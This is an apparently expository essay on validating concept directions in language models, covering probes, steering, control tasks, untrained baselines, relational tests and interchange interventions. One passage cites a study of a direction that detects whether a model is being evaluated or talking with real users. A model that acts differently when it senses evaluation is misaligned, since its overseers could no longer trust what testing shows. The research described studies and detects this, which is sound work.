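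The choice of layer matters more for steering than for reading. From layer 14 to layer 28 in Llama, the AUROC of the best truthfulness probe fell only from 0.960 to 0.937, while the effect of steering with the mean difference fell from 0.333 to 0.011. The two steering effects are not strictly comparable, because each layer had its own limit on side effects. Directions closer to the mean difference still steered more effectively in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

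The evidence covers only three models, and all the truthfulness data came from one set of questions. A change in preference also may not change the model's answer. In a related result, Sadeghi and Becker found that reading generally degraded less than steering when they moved directions between models.

Wu and colleagues had already found a gap between detection and steering across their 500 concepts. Another language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

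| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Asking the model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference steered more than twice as well. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect a concept greatly improved detection and slightly worsened steering. The word counts reached an AUROC of 0.914, close to the probe's, without using the model's activations. High scores on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a direction captures more than vocabulary. Wu and colleagues also describe their concept list as skewed towards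 individual tokens.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, seem at first to contradict all this. They steered six models with mean differences from 38 data sets, and found that steering worked better when the two groups of activations were further apart. They measured the separation by a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖Δμ‖² / (total variance in one group + total variance in the other)

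Its correlation with steering success was 0.76. However, they compared data sets, always using the mean difference, whereas Sadeghi and Becker compared directions within one data set. Both results can hold. If the mean difference separates the groups well, it will probably steer well, but adjusting the direction to separate them better may make it steer worse.

For an ontology, it makes sense to store two directions for each concept: a regularised discriminant for reading and the mean difference for steering. If the discriminant fails to steer the model, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, because the mean difference might have succeeded.

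### New topics, formats and languages

A probe that works on new examples from the same source may still depend on peculiarities of that source. The researcher therefore sets aside whole categories of text for testing. She might build an anger probe from English stories about work and family, then test it on emails, Spanish texts and stories about travel.

The clearest failure is an AUROC that stays high on new stories about work but falls to about 0.5 on stories about travel. A failure is less serious if only the cut-off is wrong. Suppose calm English texts score about 1, angry ones score about 3, and the cut-off is 2. If every Spanish text scores 2 higher, the probe will classify all of them as angry, and its accuracy will be 50% on a balanced test. Its AUROC will not change, because angry texts still score higher than calm ones. The direction works in Spanish, and only the cut-off needs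 adjusting. An AUROC well below 0.5 is a worse sign, because the probe ranks the texts in reverse order.

Averages over many categories can hide failures. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) looked for a grammaticality direction in 25 models, using the 67 data sets of BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The probe succeeded on 13.4% of the data sets in the weakest model and 94.0% in the strongest. On the data sets where it failed, accuracy was around 50%. A model with perfect probes on half the data sets and chance-level ones on the other half would average 75%, which looks like moderate success on all of them.

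Probes can also pass this kind of test. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on BLiMP and tested them on a separate set of artificially generated sentences, where they reached an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98 in six models. But a probe that passes may still be relying on vocabulary, since the static word vectors described earlier also worked on new topics. The researcher still needs to compare the probe with a classifier given only the words.

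### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe trained on randomly shuffled labels should do no better than chance on new examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports this test for a probe that sorts activations into three classes by the state of the evidence available to the model. Across 13 models, accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with the original labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels, almost exactly the one in three expected from guessing.

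If a probe trained on shuffled labels beats chance, the procedure contains a mistake, such as choosing the best layer on the test set, which raises the score even when the labels are meaningless. Shuffling does not detect confounds, such as exclamation marks in angry text, because it breaks the labels' link to the exclamation marks as well as to the anger.

Control tasks address the separate problem of a probe learning the answers itself instead of finding them in the activations. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a part-of-speech probe could learn to match the activation for "walk" with the label "verb", without using the word's role in the sentence.

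Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. "Walk" might always count as an adjective and "river" always as a verb. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising words. Its selectivity is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

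A probe that scores 95% on real parts of speech and 90% on randomly assigned ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is poor evidence that the model represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on this task, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used this measure to follow 12 linguistic concepts through the training of two models. They drew the random labels at the same frequencies as the real ones. Otherwise, if 40% of the words were nouns, a probe that always answered "noun" would score 40% on the real task but less on the control, and would appear selective without having learned anything.

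The main objection is that control tasks may be a poor comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but has only one label in a control task. The best strategy for a control task is therefore to memorise each word's label, whereas in real language the label can depend on context.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which uses a prompt to draw the labels out of the model, scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. This gave it the worst selectivity of the methods compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite ranking. The likely reason is that activations record which word the model is processing, which helps with predicting random labels too. A high control score may therefore come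 partly from information in the activations, rather than entirely from what the probe learned.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise many separate cases needs more bits, even if its final accuracy is high.

Concepts such as anger belong to whole texts, so a control that assigns random labels to single words doesn't suit them. The researcher can instead design a control for the shortcut she suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is a good example. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a task when it answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just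 by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning.

One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. This keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link to success. The real probes' average AUROC was 0.284 higher than the control probes' in Llama and 0.263 higher in Qwen, so they were detecting more than position. For an emotion probe, the researcher could shuffle the labels among stories on the same topic. If the shuffled version did almost as well as the real one, the probe would be detecting topics.

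A control task tests only for the shortcut it imitates. For example, shuffling labels within topics would not reveal that the angry stories have more exclamation marks. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they take high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property.

### Random directions and untrained networks

Another check is to replace the concept direction with a random one of the same length. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested a direction meant to separate prompts that evaluate a model from prompts written by real users. That direction reached an AUROC of at least 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models.

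Random directions have an average AUROC of 0.5 whatever the data, because reversing a direction turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2, and a random direction is as likely as its reverse. The spread of their scores is more informative. If many random directions scored 0.8 or 0.2, the two groups of texts would be easy to separate along almost any line, and a concept direction that scored 0.8 would be unremarkable. In this study the random directions' scores were tightly bunched around 0.5, so the result passes this check. Confounds are still possible, because the test prompts and the user conversations came from different collections and may differ in format.

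An untrained network is a harder comparison. It has the same architecture as the model but random weights, so it has learned nothing. Its activations still depend on the input, and random weights can preserve the differences between texts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore argues that researchers should compare a probe's performance with its performance on untrained copies of the model, not with guessing. Its experiments compared probes trained on the model with the same probes trained on 100 randomly initialised copies. On a task about spatial information, the probes did only slightly better on the trained model than on the copies, although the difference was highly significant, at about 25 standard deviations in the final layers.

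*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) found that linear probes could read several chemical properties from the activations of a network that designs drug molecules. The same probes worked almost as well on an untrained copy, scoring 0.581 for drug-likeness compared with 0.586 on the trained network. Training had changed the network, since only the trained version could design good molecules, but the probes did not detect what it had learned. Their success was therefore not evidence that the network had learned chemistry.

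A fixed threshold does not solve this problem. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) counted a feature as discoverable if its score reached 0.75. No feature passed in untrained copies of two models, but 11 of 175 passed in an untrained copy of Mistral 7B. The paper attributes such scores to the inputs' similarities to each other, which remain after random processing.

Wilam found a much clearer difference with the Python concepts. Probes had to tell real uses of a construct from the same word in other roles. Their median accuracy was 0.653 in an untrained network, 0.998 in the earliest saved version of the trained one, and 0.999 at the end of training. Between that earliest version and the end of training, the median increase in prediction error from removing the neurons most associated with a construct grew from 0.06 to 0.40 nats. Near-perfect probe accuracy therefore did not show how much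 the model depended on those neurons.

### Drawing the examples again

If the researcher collects a second set of examples in the same way, she should get nearly the same direction. How nearly depends on the number of examples per group, n, and on the signal-to-noise ratio that Bhattarai and Alhanai use. When the variation is spread over many dimensions, the cosine between two independent estimates of the mean difference should be roughly

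n × SNR / (n × SNR + 1)

With a ratio of 0.1, ten examples per group give a cosine of about 0.5, and 72 give about 0.88. A direction extracted from ten examples may therefore be mostly noise, even if the model has a good direction for the concept.

Wilam builds this check into a "calibrated concept profile", which has one number for each of the model's 147,456 neurons. Wilam subtracts a neuron's average activation on the contrast prompts from its average on prompts with the concept, then divides the difference by the neuron's usual standard deviation. A value of 2 means that the neuron's average activation is two standard deviations higher on prompts with the concept. Wilam generates all the prompts twice and compares the two resulting profiles.

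The median cosine between them was 0.986 in the trained model and about 0.71 in an untrained network. A direction can thus be fairly repeatable even when the model hasn't learned the concept, because both sets of prompts contain the same regularities. The two sets also shared the same basic code patterns and differed only in what surrounded them, so the agreement overstates how well the profile would hold for new patterns. Wilam therefore estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the patterns.

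Comparing two draws from one recipe also doesn't show how much the direction depends on the recipe. When Wilam changed the mixture of variable names, nesting and other surroundings, the profile moved a median of 2.34 times as far as between the two draws. Given the median agreement of 0.986, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.92. For an emotion direction, the researcher could vary the proportions of topics and story lengths in the same way and include the resulting movement in the direction's margin of error.

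## Checking that the concepts relate to each other as the ontology says

An ontology usually describes how its concepts relate, as well as which concepts exist. It may include the claims that calm is the opposite of anger, that no animal is both a cat and a dog, that spaniels are a kind of dog, or that lonely people tend to be less satisfied with life. Once a researcher can read the concepts from a model's internals, she can turn each of these claims into a prediction about the concepts' scores.

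| Relation | Prediction | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites (calm, angry) | One score falls as the other rises | Both scores rise on the same texts |
| Exclusion (cat, dog) | The scores for one animal are never both high, but can both be low | One animal exceeds both cut-offs |
| Kind and sub-kind (dog, spaniel) | Whatever scores as a spaniel also scores as a dog, but not the reverse | Some spaniels do not score as dogs |
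| Traits that go together (anxiety, loneliness) | Across people, the scores correlate about as strongly as the theory says | The correlation is missing, or far too strong |

*Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) defines the sub-kind relation as a logical implication. For example, if something is a cat, it is an animal. The prediction for sub-kinds follows from this definition.

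### Why cosine similarity is a poor test

Many studies skip the scores and compare the directions themselves by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is convenient, but it can't represent every relation in the table. The cosine between "spaniel" and "dog" is the same in either order, so it doesn't show which is the kind and which is the sub-kind.

The cosine also depends on which examples the researcher used. Suppose a model represents fear and sadness by perpendicular directions f and s of equal length. In the researcher's stories, 80% of the frightened characters are also sad, compared with 20% of the others, and the same is true with the two emotions swapped. As with the exclamation marks in the angry texts, the mean difference for fear is then f + 0.6s, and for sadness it is s + 0.6f. The cosine between these mean differences is 1.2/1.36, or about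 0.88, even though the model's own directions for the two emotions are perpendicular. To avoid this, the researcher can write equal numbers of stories with both emotions, with neither, and with each one alone.

The cosine between two directions also depends on the scale at which a model stores each number. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If another model stored the first number three times as large, they would become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Later layers could divide that number by three, and the output would stay the same. Real models also normalise whole activations between layers, so the rescaling would have some effect on the output, but a few very large numbers can still dominate a cosine.

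Finally, the usual inner product, which multiplies matching numbers and adds the products, is not the only one. Another is uᵀS⁻¹v, which corrects for the within-class covariance S and does not change when the activations are stretched. In the toy model of the previous section, the mean difference for anger was (1, 0). If the mean difference for informality is (0, 1), the cosine between them is 0 with the usual inner product but −0.95 with the corrected one. Whether the two directions count as unrelated or almost opposite therefore depends on the inner product, which the ontology does not specify.

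Comparing a cosine with cosines for control concepts extracted in the same way makes it more informative, but scores on balanced texts are still a more direct test.

### Defining a concept by its relations

Relations can also help to find a concept. In a LessWrong post, Hänni proposes writing down the relations that a concept should satisfy and searching the model for something that satisfies them. This resembles Ramsification, a method in philosophy. Given a theory with undefined terms and claims such as "electrons have charge" and "electrons cause lightning", one picks the meanings of "electron" and "charge" that make the theory as true as possible.

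The main example is a method that Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find truth in language models without labelled examples. They look for a score p between 0 and 1 such that a statement Q and its negation have scores that sum to one:

p(Q) + p(not Q) = 1

A score of 0.5 for everything would satisfy this, so they also require one of the two scores to be close to 0. The search then minimises the total, over many statements, of

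(1 − p(Q) − p(not Q))² + min(p(Q), p(not Q))²

If "Dolphins are birds" scores 0.1 and "Dolphins are not birds" scores 0.8, the penalty is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If both score 0.5, the penalty is 0.25. The researcher doesn't need to label which statement is true.

However, properties other than truth also satisfy the constraint. A falsehood score, 1 − p, satisfies it equally well, so the researcher still has to work out which end of the scale means "true". More generally, any property that belongs to exactly one member of each pair satisfies it perfectly. If every negation contains "not", for example, the property "does not contain the word 'not'" scores 1 for the original statement and 0 for its negation, which sum to one.

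Burns and colleagues had this problem because each of their pairs consisted of the same question followed by "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other. Hänni explains that the property of ending in "Yes" satisfies both requirements. Burns and colleagues therefore subtracted the average activation of all texts ending in "Yes" from the activation of each of those texts before searching, and did the same for the texts ending in "No".

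Checking more relations can rule out more of these rival interpretations. "The door is open" and "The door is shut" contradict each other without the word "not", so a detector for that word would fail by giving both the same score. But some rival interpretations fit even a long list of relations. Hänni suggests looking for a model's utilities, meaning how much it values different outcomes, by requiring the utility of a gamble to be the weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The expected number of apples also has this property, whether or not the model values apples.

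Adding relations also has a drawback, because each one assumes something about how the model works. A model might represent truth without applying every rule of logic, and a search based on all the rules would then miss that representation. Hänni proposes the general framework, but most of the suggested experiments have not yet been run. I think relations work better as a check on a direction that the researcher found with labelled examples than as a replacement for the labels.

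### Validity and plausibility

Logical validity and plausibility should be distinct. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. For example, "All labradors are cats, and all labradors are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid but has a false conclusion. People often confuse the two and accept invalid arguments for things they already believe.

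Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested whether language models also confuse the two. They built 1,280 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion). Half of the conclusions were true in the real world and half were false. Ten models judged whether each argument was valid and, in a separate task, whether each conclusion was true.

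Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged every valid argument with a plausible conclusion, but only 61% of those with an implausible one. It judged invalid arguments correctly 98% of the time when the conclusion was implausible and 67.5% of the time when it was plausible. Bertolazzi and colleagues average the two gaps in accuracy to get a "content effect" of 0.348, where 0 means plausibility makes no difference to the model's answers and 1 means it fully determines them.

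They then calculated a direction for each concept as a mean difference in the activations just before the answer. In their two main models, the cosine between the validity and plausibility directions was 0.48 to 0.64. The two control concepts were harmlessness and whether one word names a broader category than another, which they tested with the same animal and object words as the syllogisms. The controls' cosines with validity were between −0.17 and 0.13, so a shared two-way format or vocabulary does not seem to explain the similarity between validity and plausibility.

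Steering gave stronger evidence. At some late layers, steering along the plausibility direction changed a large share of the models' judgements about validity, and steering along the validity direction changed a large share of their judgements about truth. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 higher cosine between the two directions was associated with a content effect about 0.06 higher.

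But the examples may have inflated the cosine. Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the syllogisms by the model's own answers, and the model tends to call plausible arguments valid. If the four kinds of syllogism are equally common, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracies imply that 68% of the arguments it calls valid have plausible conclusions, compared with 33% of those it calls invalid. Even if the model represented the two concepts as perpendicular directions of equal length, this imbalance would produce a cosine of about 0.33. A researcher could remove this effect by calculating the validity direction separately for plausible and implausible conclusions and averaging the two.

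Another possible explanation is that the two directions share a component for "correct", since "valid" and "true" both describe something as correct and neither control concept does. That component would affect the answer to either question, while earlier layers could still represent validity and plausibility separately.

The results with written reasoning also make it hard to treat the cosine as a measure of confusion. Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell to 0.096 when it reasoned step by step before answering, but across the models, the cosines did not differ significantly between prompts with and without this reasoning. The directions can be just as closely aligned in a model that mostly gets the distinction right.

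### A whole network of relations

Psychological questionnaires let researchers test many relations at once. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used 272 Taiwanese university students' answers to seven questionnaires. These contain 16 subscales, each a group of questions about one trait, such as loneliness, life satisfaction or extraversion. The students' answers give a correlation for each of the 120 pairs of subscales.

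Hsu and colleagues gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and had the model predict that student's answers to the others. They recorded the activation just before each prediction and trained a linear probe to estimate the student's real answer from it. They then correlated the estimated subscale scores across students and compared these 120 correlations with the human ones. In Llama 8B Instruct, the two sets correlated at r = 0.83.

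They used the Mantel test to judge a match like this. An ordinary significance test would treat the 120 pairs as independent, but each subscale appears in 15 of them, so one unusual subscale can affect all 15. The Mantel test first calculates the correlation between the two tables. It then shuffles the names of the subscales in one table, moving each row together with its column, and calculates the correlation again. "Loneliness" might take the place of "extraversion", with all its relations intact. After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles in which the correlation was at least as high as in the real arrangement. A p-value of 0.009 means that this happened in about 90 of the 10,000 shuffles.

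The test compares only the pattern of the correlations, so it would not detect if the correlations in one table were all exaggerated. The probe's estimates were exaggerated in this way. Where human correlations differed by 0.10, the estimated correlations differed by about 0.17.

The match of 0.83 is also less impressive than it looks, because Hsu and colleagues trained the probe on the students' real answers. In a control experiment, they replaced the activations with random mixtures of simulated people's trait scores plus noise, and the same procedure matched the human pattern at 0.97 or better. The probe can therefore reproduce the human correlations from any activations that carry information about a person's traits, however that information is arranged. Even the smallest model they probed, Qwen 0.5B Instruct, reached 0.73.

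They tested the arrangement more directly by extracting a direction for each subscale from two sets of prompts, one containing the highest possible answers on that subscale and the other the lowest. Answers to everything else were random, which avoids the problem of correlated examples described above. They also steered Llama 8B Instruct along one subscale at a time and measured how its answers on all the others changed. Before comparing these changes with the human correlations, they subtracted the average effect of each direction and the average change in each answer, so that a direction that raised every answer wouldn't count as a match.

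| Compared with the human correlations, in Llama 8B Instruct | r |
|---|---|
| Correlations between scores estimated from activations | 0.83 |
| Cosines between the subscales' directions | 0.37 |
| Effects of steering with directions taken from a probe | 0.28 (p = 0.009) |
| Effects of steering with mean differences | 0.14 (p = 0.216) |

The match weakens as the test moves from what a probe can read towards what changes the answers. The last result is inconclusive because it covers only the nine subscales whose directions were reliable enough, which leaves 36 pairs instead of 120. The pushes also had a fixed size, regardless of how large the model's activations were. Hsu and colleagues describe the steering as exploratory and do not claim that the model uses these directions to predict the students' answers.

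The cosines matched human correlations best in Qwen 14B Instruct, at 0.66. But the researchers chose the layer using that same measure, and the figure was 0.51 at a layer fixed by a simple rule. The figure never exceeded 0.14 in the seven models without instruction training. Yet one of them, Qwen 14B Base, gave answers that reproduced and exaggerated the human correlations. A model can behave as if two traits go together even when the cosine between their directions does not match, so a failed cosine test is weak evidence that the relation is absent.

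### Hierarchies of classes

Class hierarchies are another large set of relations to test. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, extracted them from 13 models that convert images and texts into vectors in a shared space. For each class, such as "cat" or "truck", they averaged the vectors of its images or of its descriptions. They joined the two classes whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity, replaced those vectors with their average, and repeated this until all the classes belonged to one tree. They then named each join after the closest WordNet entry.

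They explicitly assume that a high cosine means a close relation. This is more reasonable for image-text models than for language models, because most image-text models are trained using cosines to match images with texts. But two concepts can be similar without one being a sub-kind of the other, and the method always produces a tree, even from classes with no natural hierarchy.

Schwalbe and colleagues compared the trees with three human ontologies by scoring every link in the trees. A link scores 1 if the human ontology leads from the first concept down to the second in at most two steps, less if the path is longer, and 0 if there is no path. For example, a link from "animal" to "canine" scores 1 because it skips only "mammal", while a link from "canine" to "equine" scores 0.

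Trees built from descriptions agreed with the human ontologies slightly more than trees built from images, by 0.015 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The image vectors were much better for recognising pictures, with 74% correct compared with 52% for the description vectors. Models that recognised pictures more accurately tended to have less human-like trees. In one tree built from images alone, "bird" and "deer" were grouped under a name that refers to birds. Keser and colleagues had earlier illustrated how this could happen with a model that might group animals by the usual background of their photographs, which helps it to recognise them but has little to do with biology.

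A tree extracted from a model may also describe that model poorly. Schwalbe and colleagues classified pictures by starting at the top of the tree and following the closest branch at each step. With 10 classes, this was 94% as accurate as comparing the picture with every class directly, but with 1,000 classes it was only 26% as accurate. Agreement between a large extracted tree and a human ontology is therefore weak evidence of how the model classifies.

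*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's mistakes and uncertainty instead of cosines. If a model has learned that oaks and maples are trees, it should confuse them with each other more often than with buses. The method adds up the probabilities the model assigns to the members of each category and measures how much uncertainty remains.

Suppose a model gives 60% to "oak", 20% to "maple" and 20% to "pine". The uncertainty is 1.37 bits, but it falls to zero when the three are grouped as "tree". With 60% for "shark", 20% for "whale" and 20% for "dolphin", the uncertainty is also 1.37 bits at first, but it falls only to 0.97 bits after grouping, because sharks are fish and the other two are aquatic mammals.

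In an image classifier with 100 classes, 74% of the uncertainty about pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women disappeared when those classes were merged into "people". But the human categories fit poorly overall, since about half of the classifier's mistakes involved at least four unrelated categories. This method tests only outputs, so it can show that a model behaves according to a hierarchy, but not how its activations represent one.

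### Merging, splitting or redefining

When a relation fails the test, the researcher should first repeat it with balanced examples, since the problem may be how she extracted the directions. If the relation fails again, she can change the ontology.

She should merge two concepts if their scores don't differ on any text and steering with either has the same effect. The image classifier's categories include "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2", which are separate only because the data set allows five classes per category. Boggust and colleagues found that "vehicles 2" did not account for the model's uncertainty, and there is no good reason to keep the two apart.

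Splitting a concept makes sense when its name covers different things. In another experiment, a language model gave some probability to "professional" in all 4,994 sentences about people's occupations. One expert Boggust and colleagues interviewed suspected that the word often appears in training data in phrases like "she is a professional", which don't name an occupation. Researchers could give the two uses separate entries in the ontology and test each one.

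The researcher might redefine the categories for sharks, whales and dolphins. The pictures were 32 pixels wide, too small to show gills or blowholes, so a category based on appearance, such as "large ocean animals", would describe the model better. The choice depends on what the ontology is for. Someone who needs the model to distinguish fish from mammals should keep the biological categories and record that the model has not learned them.

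Validity and plausibility should stay separate entries, because merging them would hide an error that a researcher would want to detect. Qwen2.5-32B can mostly distinguish the two when it reasons in writing. Without written reasoning, Bertolazzi and colleagues reduced its content effect (the influence of plausibility on its judgements of validity) from 0.348 to 0.072 by adding the average difference between its activations on the validity and plausibility tasks. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 81.6% to 82.2%. It is better to replace "independent" in the ontology with "plausibility influences judgements of validity" and to estimate the directions again from balanced examples.

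Any such change needs a test on new examples, for the same reason that she wrote down her thresholds in advance.

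## Testing whether the model uses a concept

A model may not use a direction even if the direction is easy to read, stays much the same when recomputed from new examples, and has the right relations to other concepts. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change activations along the direction and see how the output changes. The three common ways to do this test different things.

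### Steering, ablation and interchange

Steering tests whether adding the concept is enough to change the behaviour. If v is the concept direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the push, the new activation is

h′ = h + αv

Ablation tests whether the behaviour needs the concept. It removes the part of the activation that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

An interchange intervention tests whether the direction carries the variable that its label names. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, called the base and the source, and gives the base the source's score:

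h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · v)v

In the first toy model, the anger direction was (0.6, 0, 0.8). Ablating anger from the insulting email, (2, 5, 1), gives (0.8, 5, −0.6), which scores 0 for anger. An interchange that replaces the recipe's anger with the email's changes the recipe from (−1, 5, 0.5) to (0.32, 5, 2.26), which scores 2.0, the same as the email.

Steering the recipe with a strength of 3 gave it a score of 2.8, higher than the insulting email's. Steering can thus produce a higher score than any real text does, and the model's response may then be poor evidence of how it normally works. An interchange keeps the score within the range of real inputs, although the activation as a whole can still be unusual.

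If steering makes the recipe angrier, the model can express anger in a recipe. Anger may still play no part when the model writes recipes normally. Ablation comes closer to testing that, but a negative result is ambiguous, because the model may have a second copy of the concept or compute it again in a later layer. A score of zero may not be neutral either. If ordinary texts score about 5 on some direction, setting the score to zero is itself a large push. Researchers can instead set it to the ordinary average m:

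h′ = h − (h · v − m)v

Concept erasure is a stricter form of ablation whose goal is to remove a concept so that no linear probe can recover it. Removing the direction of the best probe isn't enough. In the toy model with two numbers, the mean difference was (1, 0) and the best probe pointed along (0.47, −0.88). After the probe's direction is removed, the angry and calm groups still have different averages, and a new probe reaches an AUROC of 0.61. Removing the mean difference instead leaves only the second number, on which the groups are identical, so every probe falls to 0.5. Iterative nullspace projection, one erasure method, trains a probe, removes its direction and repeats until new probes fail.

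The researcher then has to test the model's behaviour as well as the probes. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers in 11 models. Steering along it changed the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points in one model, Qwen2-7B. Erasing the relevant subspace (a set of several directions) reduced detection of correctness to chance, which they count as evidence that the subspace is necessary. But this result shows only that the subspace is necessary for detecting correctness. To show that the model needs it, they would have to show that the model answers worse after the erasure.

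### A worked interchange test

Suppose a model is instructed to send each customer's email to the department that handles their problem, where angry customers go to a manager and everyone else goes to a clerk. The researcher believes that the model computes two variables, anger and topic, and that a certain direction in its activations represents anger.

The base input is a calm email: "My parcel is two days late. Could you check where it is?" The model answers "parcels clerk". The source is an angry email: "You charged me twice and nobody picks up the phone. This is a disgrace!" The model answers "billing manager". The researcher replaces the base activation's anger score with the source's and lets the model finish. If the direction represents only anger, the model should answer "parcels manager".

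That answer differs from both original ones, which makes the test informative. If the model still outputs "parcels clerk", the swap had no effect. If it outputs "billing manager", the direction also transferred the topic. If it outputs nonsense, the swap probably damaged the activation.

The researcher repeats this with other pairs. The outputs in this table are invented:

| Base | Source | Predicted output | Actual output | Match |
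|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, parcel | Angry, bill | Parcels manager | Parcels manager | Yes |
| Angry, parcel | Calm, bill | Parcels clerk | Parcels clerk | Yes |
| Calm, bill | Angry, parcel | Billing manager | Billing manager | Yes |
| Angry, bill | Calm, parcel | Billing clerk | Billing manager | No |
| Calm, bill | Angry, parcel | Billing manager | Parcels manager | No |
| Calm, parcel | Calm, bill | Parcels clerk | Parcels clerk | Yes |

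The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs that match, here 4 out of 6, or 67%. The last pair would match even if the direction did nothing, because both emails are calm. Excluding it gives a fairer score of 3 out of 5, or 60%. If half of the pairs had the same level of anger, a useless direction would score 50%, so researchers should separately report the pairs where the swap is expected to change the model's answer. They should also exclude emails that the model sorts wrongly before any swap.

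### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

The email test is a small example of causal abstraction, a precise definition of what it means for a network to carry out a simpler algorithm. The researcher first writes down the algorithm, with its variables and the rule that connects them to the output. She then assigns each variable to a part of the network's activations. This assignment is called an alignment. Finally, she sets "anger" to "angry" in the algorithm, makes the matching swap in the network's activations, and compares the outputs. If they agree for every combination of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers accept partial agreement and report how often the outputs agree, which is called the interchange accuracy.

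The researcher may not know which direction to assign to anger. Distributed alignment search learns it from the swaps themselves:

1. She chooses a layer, a position in the input and a number of dimensions k, and sets some pairs of inputs aside for testing.
2. She starts with k random perpendicular directions of length 1, written as the columns of a matrix R.
3. For each training pair, she replaces the base's component in those directions with the source's, which gives h′ = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base).
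4. She lets the rest of the model run and measures how much probability it gives to the output that the algorithm predicts.
5. She adjusts R to raise that probability, leaving the model's own weights unchanged, and repeats the last two steps many times.
6. She measures the interchange accuracy on the pairs she set aside, and tries other values of k to find the smallest that works well.

The resulting subspace may not contain the mean difference, so the two are worth comparing when validating an ontology. If the learned direction and the mean difference are nearly perpendicular, the probe may detect something other than what the swap changes.

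Cho and colleagues used this search to estimate how many dimensions the correctness signal needs. They trained the subspace so that swapping it between correct and incorrect answers would reverse the prediction, and concluded that the signal has at most five causal dimensions. They don't identify what each dimension represents. Their test also has only one variable with two values, so a successful swap just gives the source's output. Any subspace that determines the model's verdict would pass, whether or not it represents correctness. The email test avoids this because the topic has to stay the same when the anger changes.

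### Swaps that act through an inactive pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes how a swap can succeed even though the model doesn't normally use the direction. This happens when the direction combines two parts: one that varies with the concept but doesn't affect later layers, and one that can affect later layers but is inactive on ordinary inputs.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is −1 for calm emails and 1 for angry ones, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second is always 0, but if it were 1, the model would answer "manager". The model normally detects anger in some other way. The researcher's search returns the direction (0.71, 0.71).

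The calm base is (−1, 0) and the angry source is (1, 0), so their scores are −0.71 and 0.71. The swap adds the difference of 1.41 along the direction, which moves the base by (1, 1) to (0, 1), an activation that never occurs with a real email. The second number is now 1, and the model answers "manager", as the label predicts. But swapping only the first number would have had no effect, because no later part of the model uses it, and swapping only the second would have had no effect either, because it is 0 in both activations.

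Distributed alignment search is vulnerable to this problem because it looks for whatever produces the desired output. The mean difference is safer. In this example it is (2, 0), because the second number has the same average in both groups. Swapping along that direction has no effect, which is the correct result.

Researchers can check a learned direction by splitting it into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, then repeating the swap with only the first part. The effect would survive if the direction represented anger in a form the model uses, but in the example it disappears.

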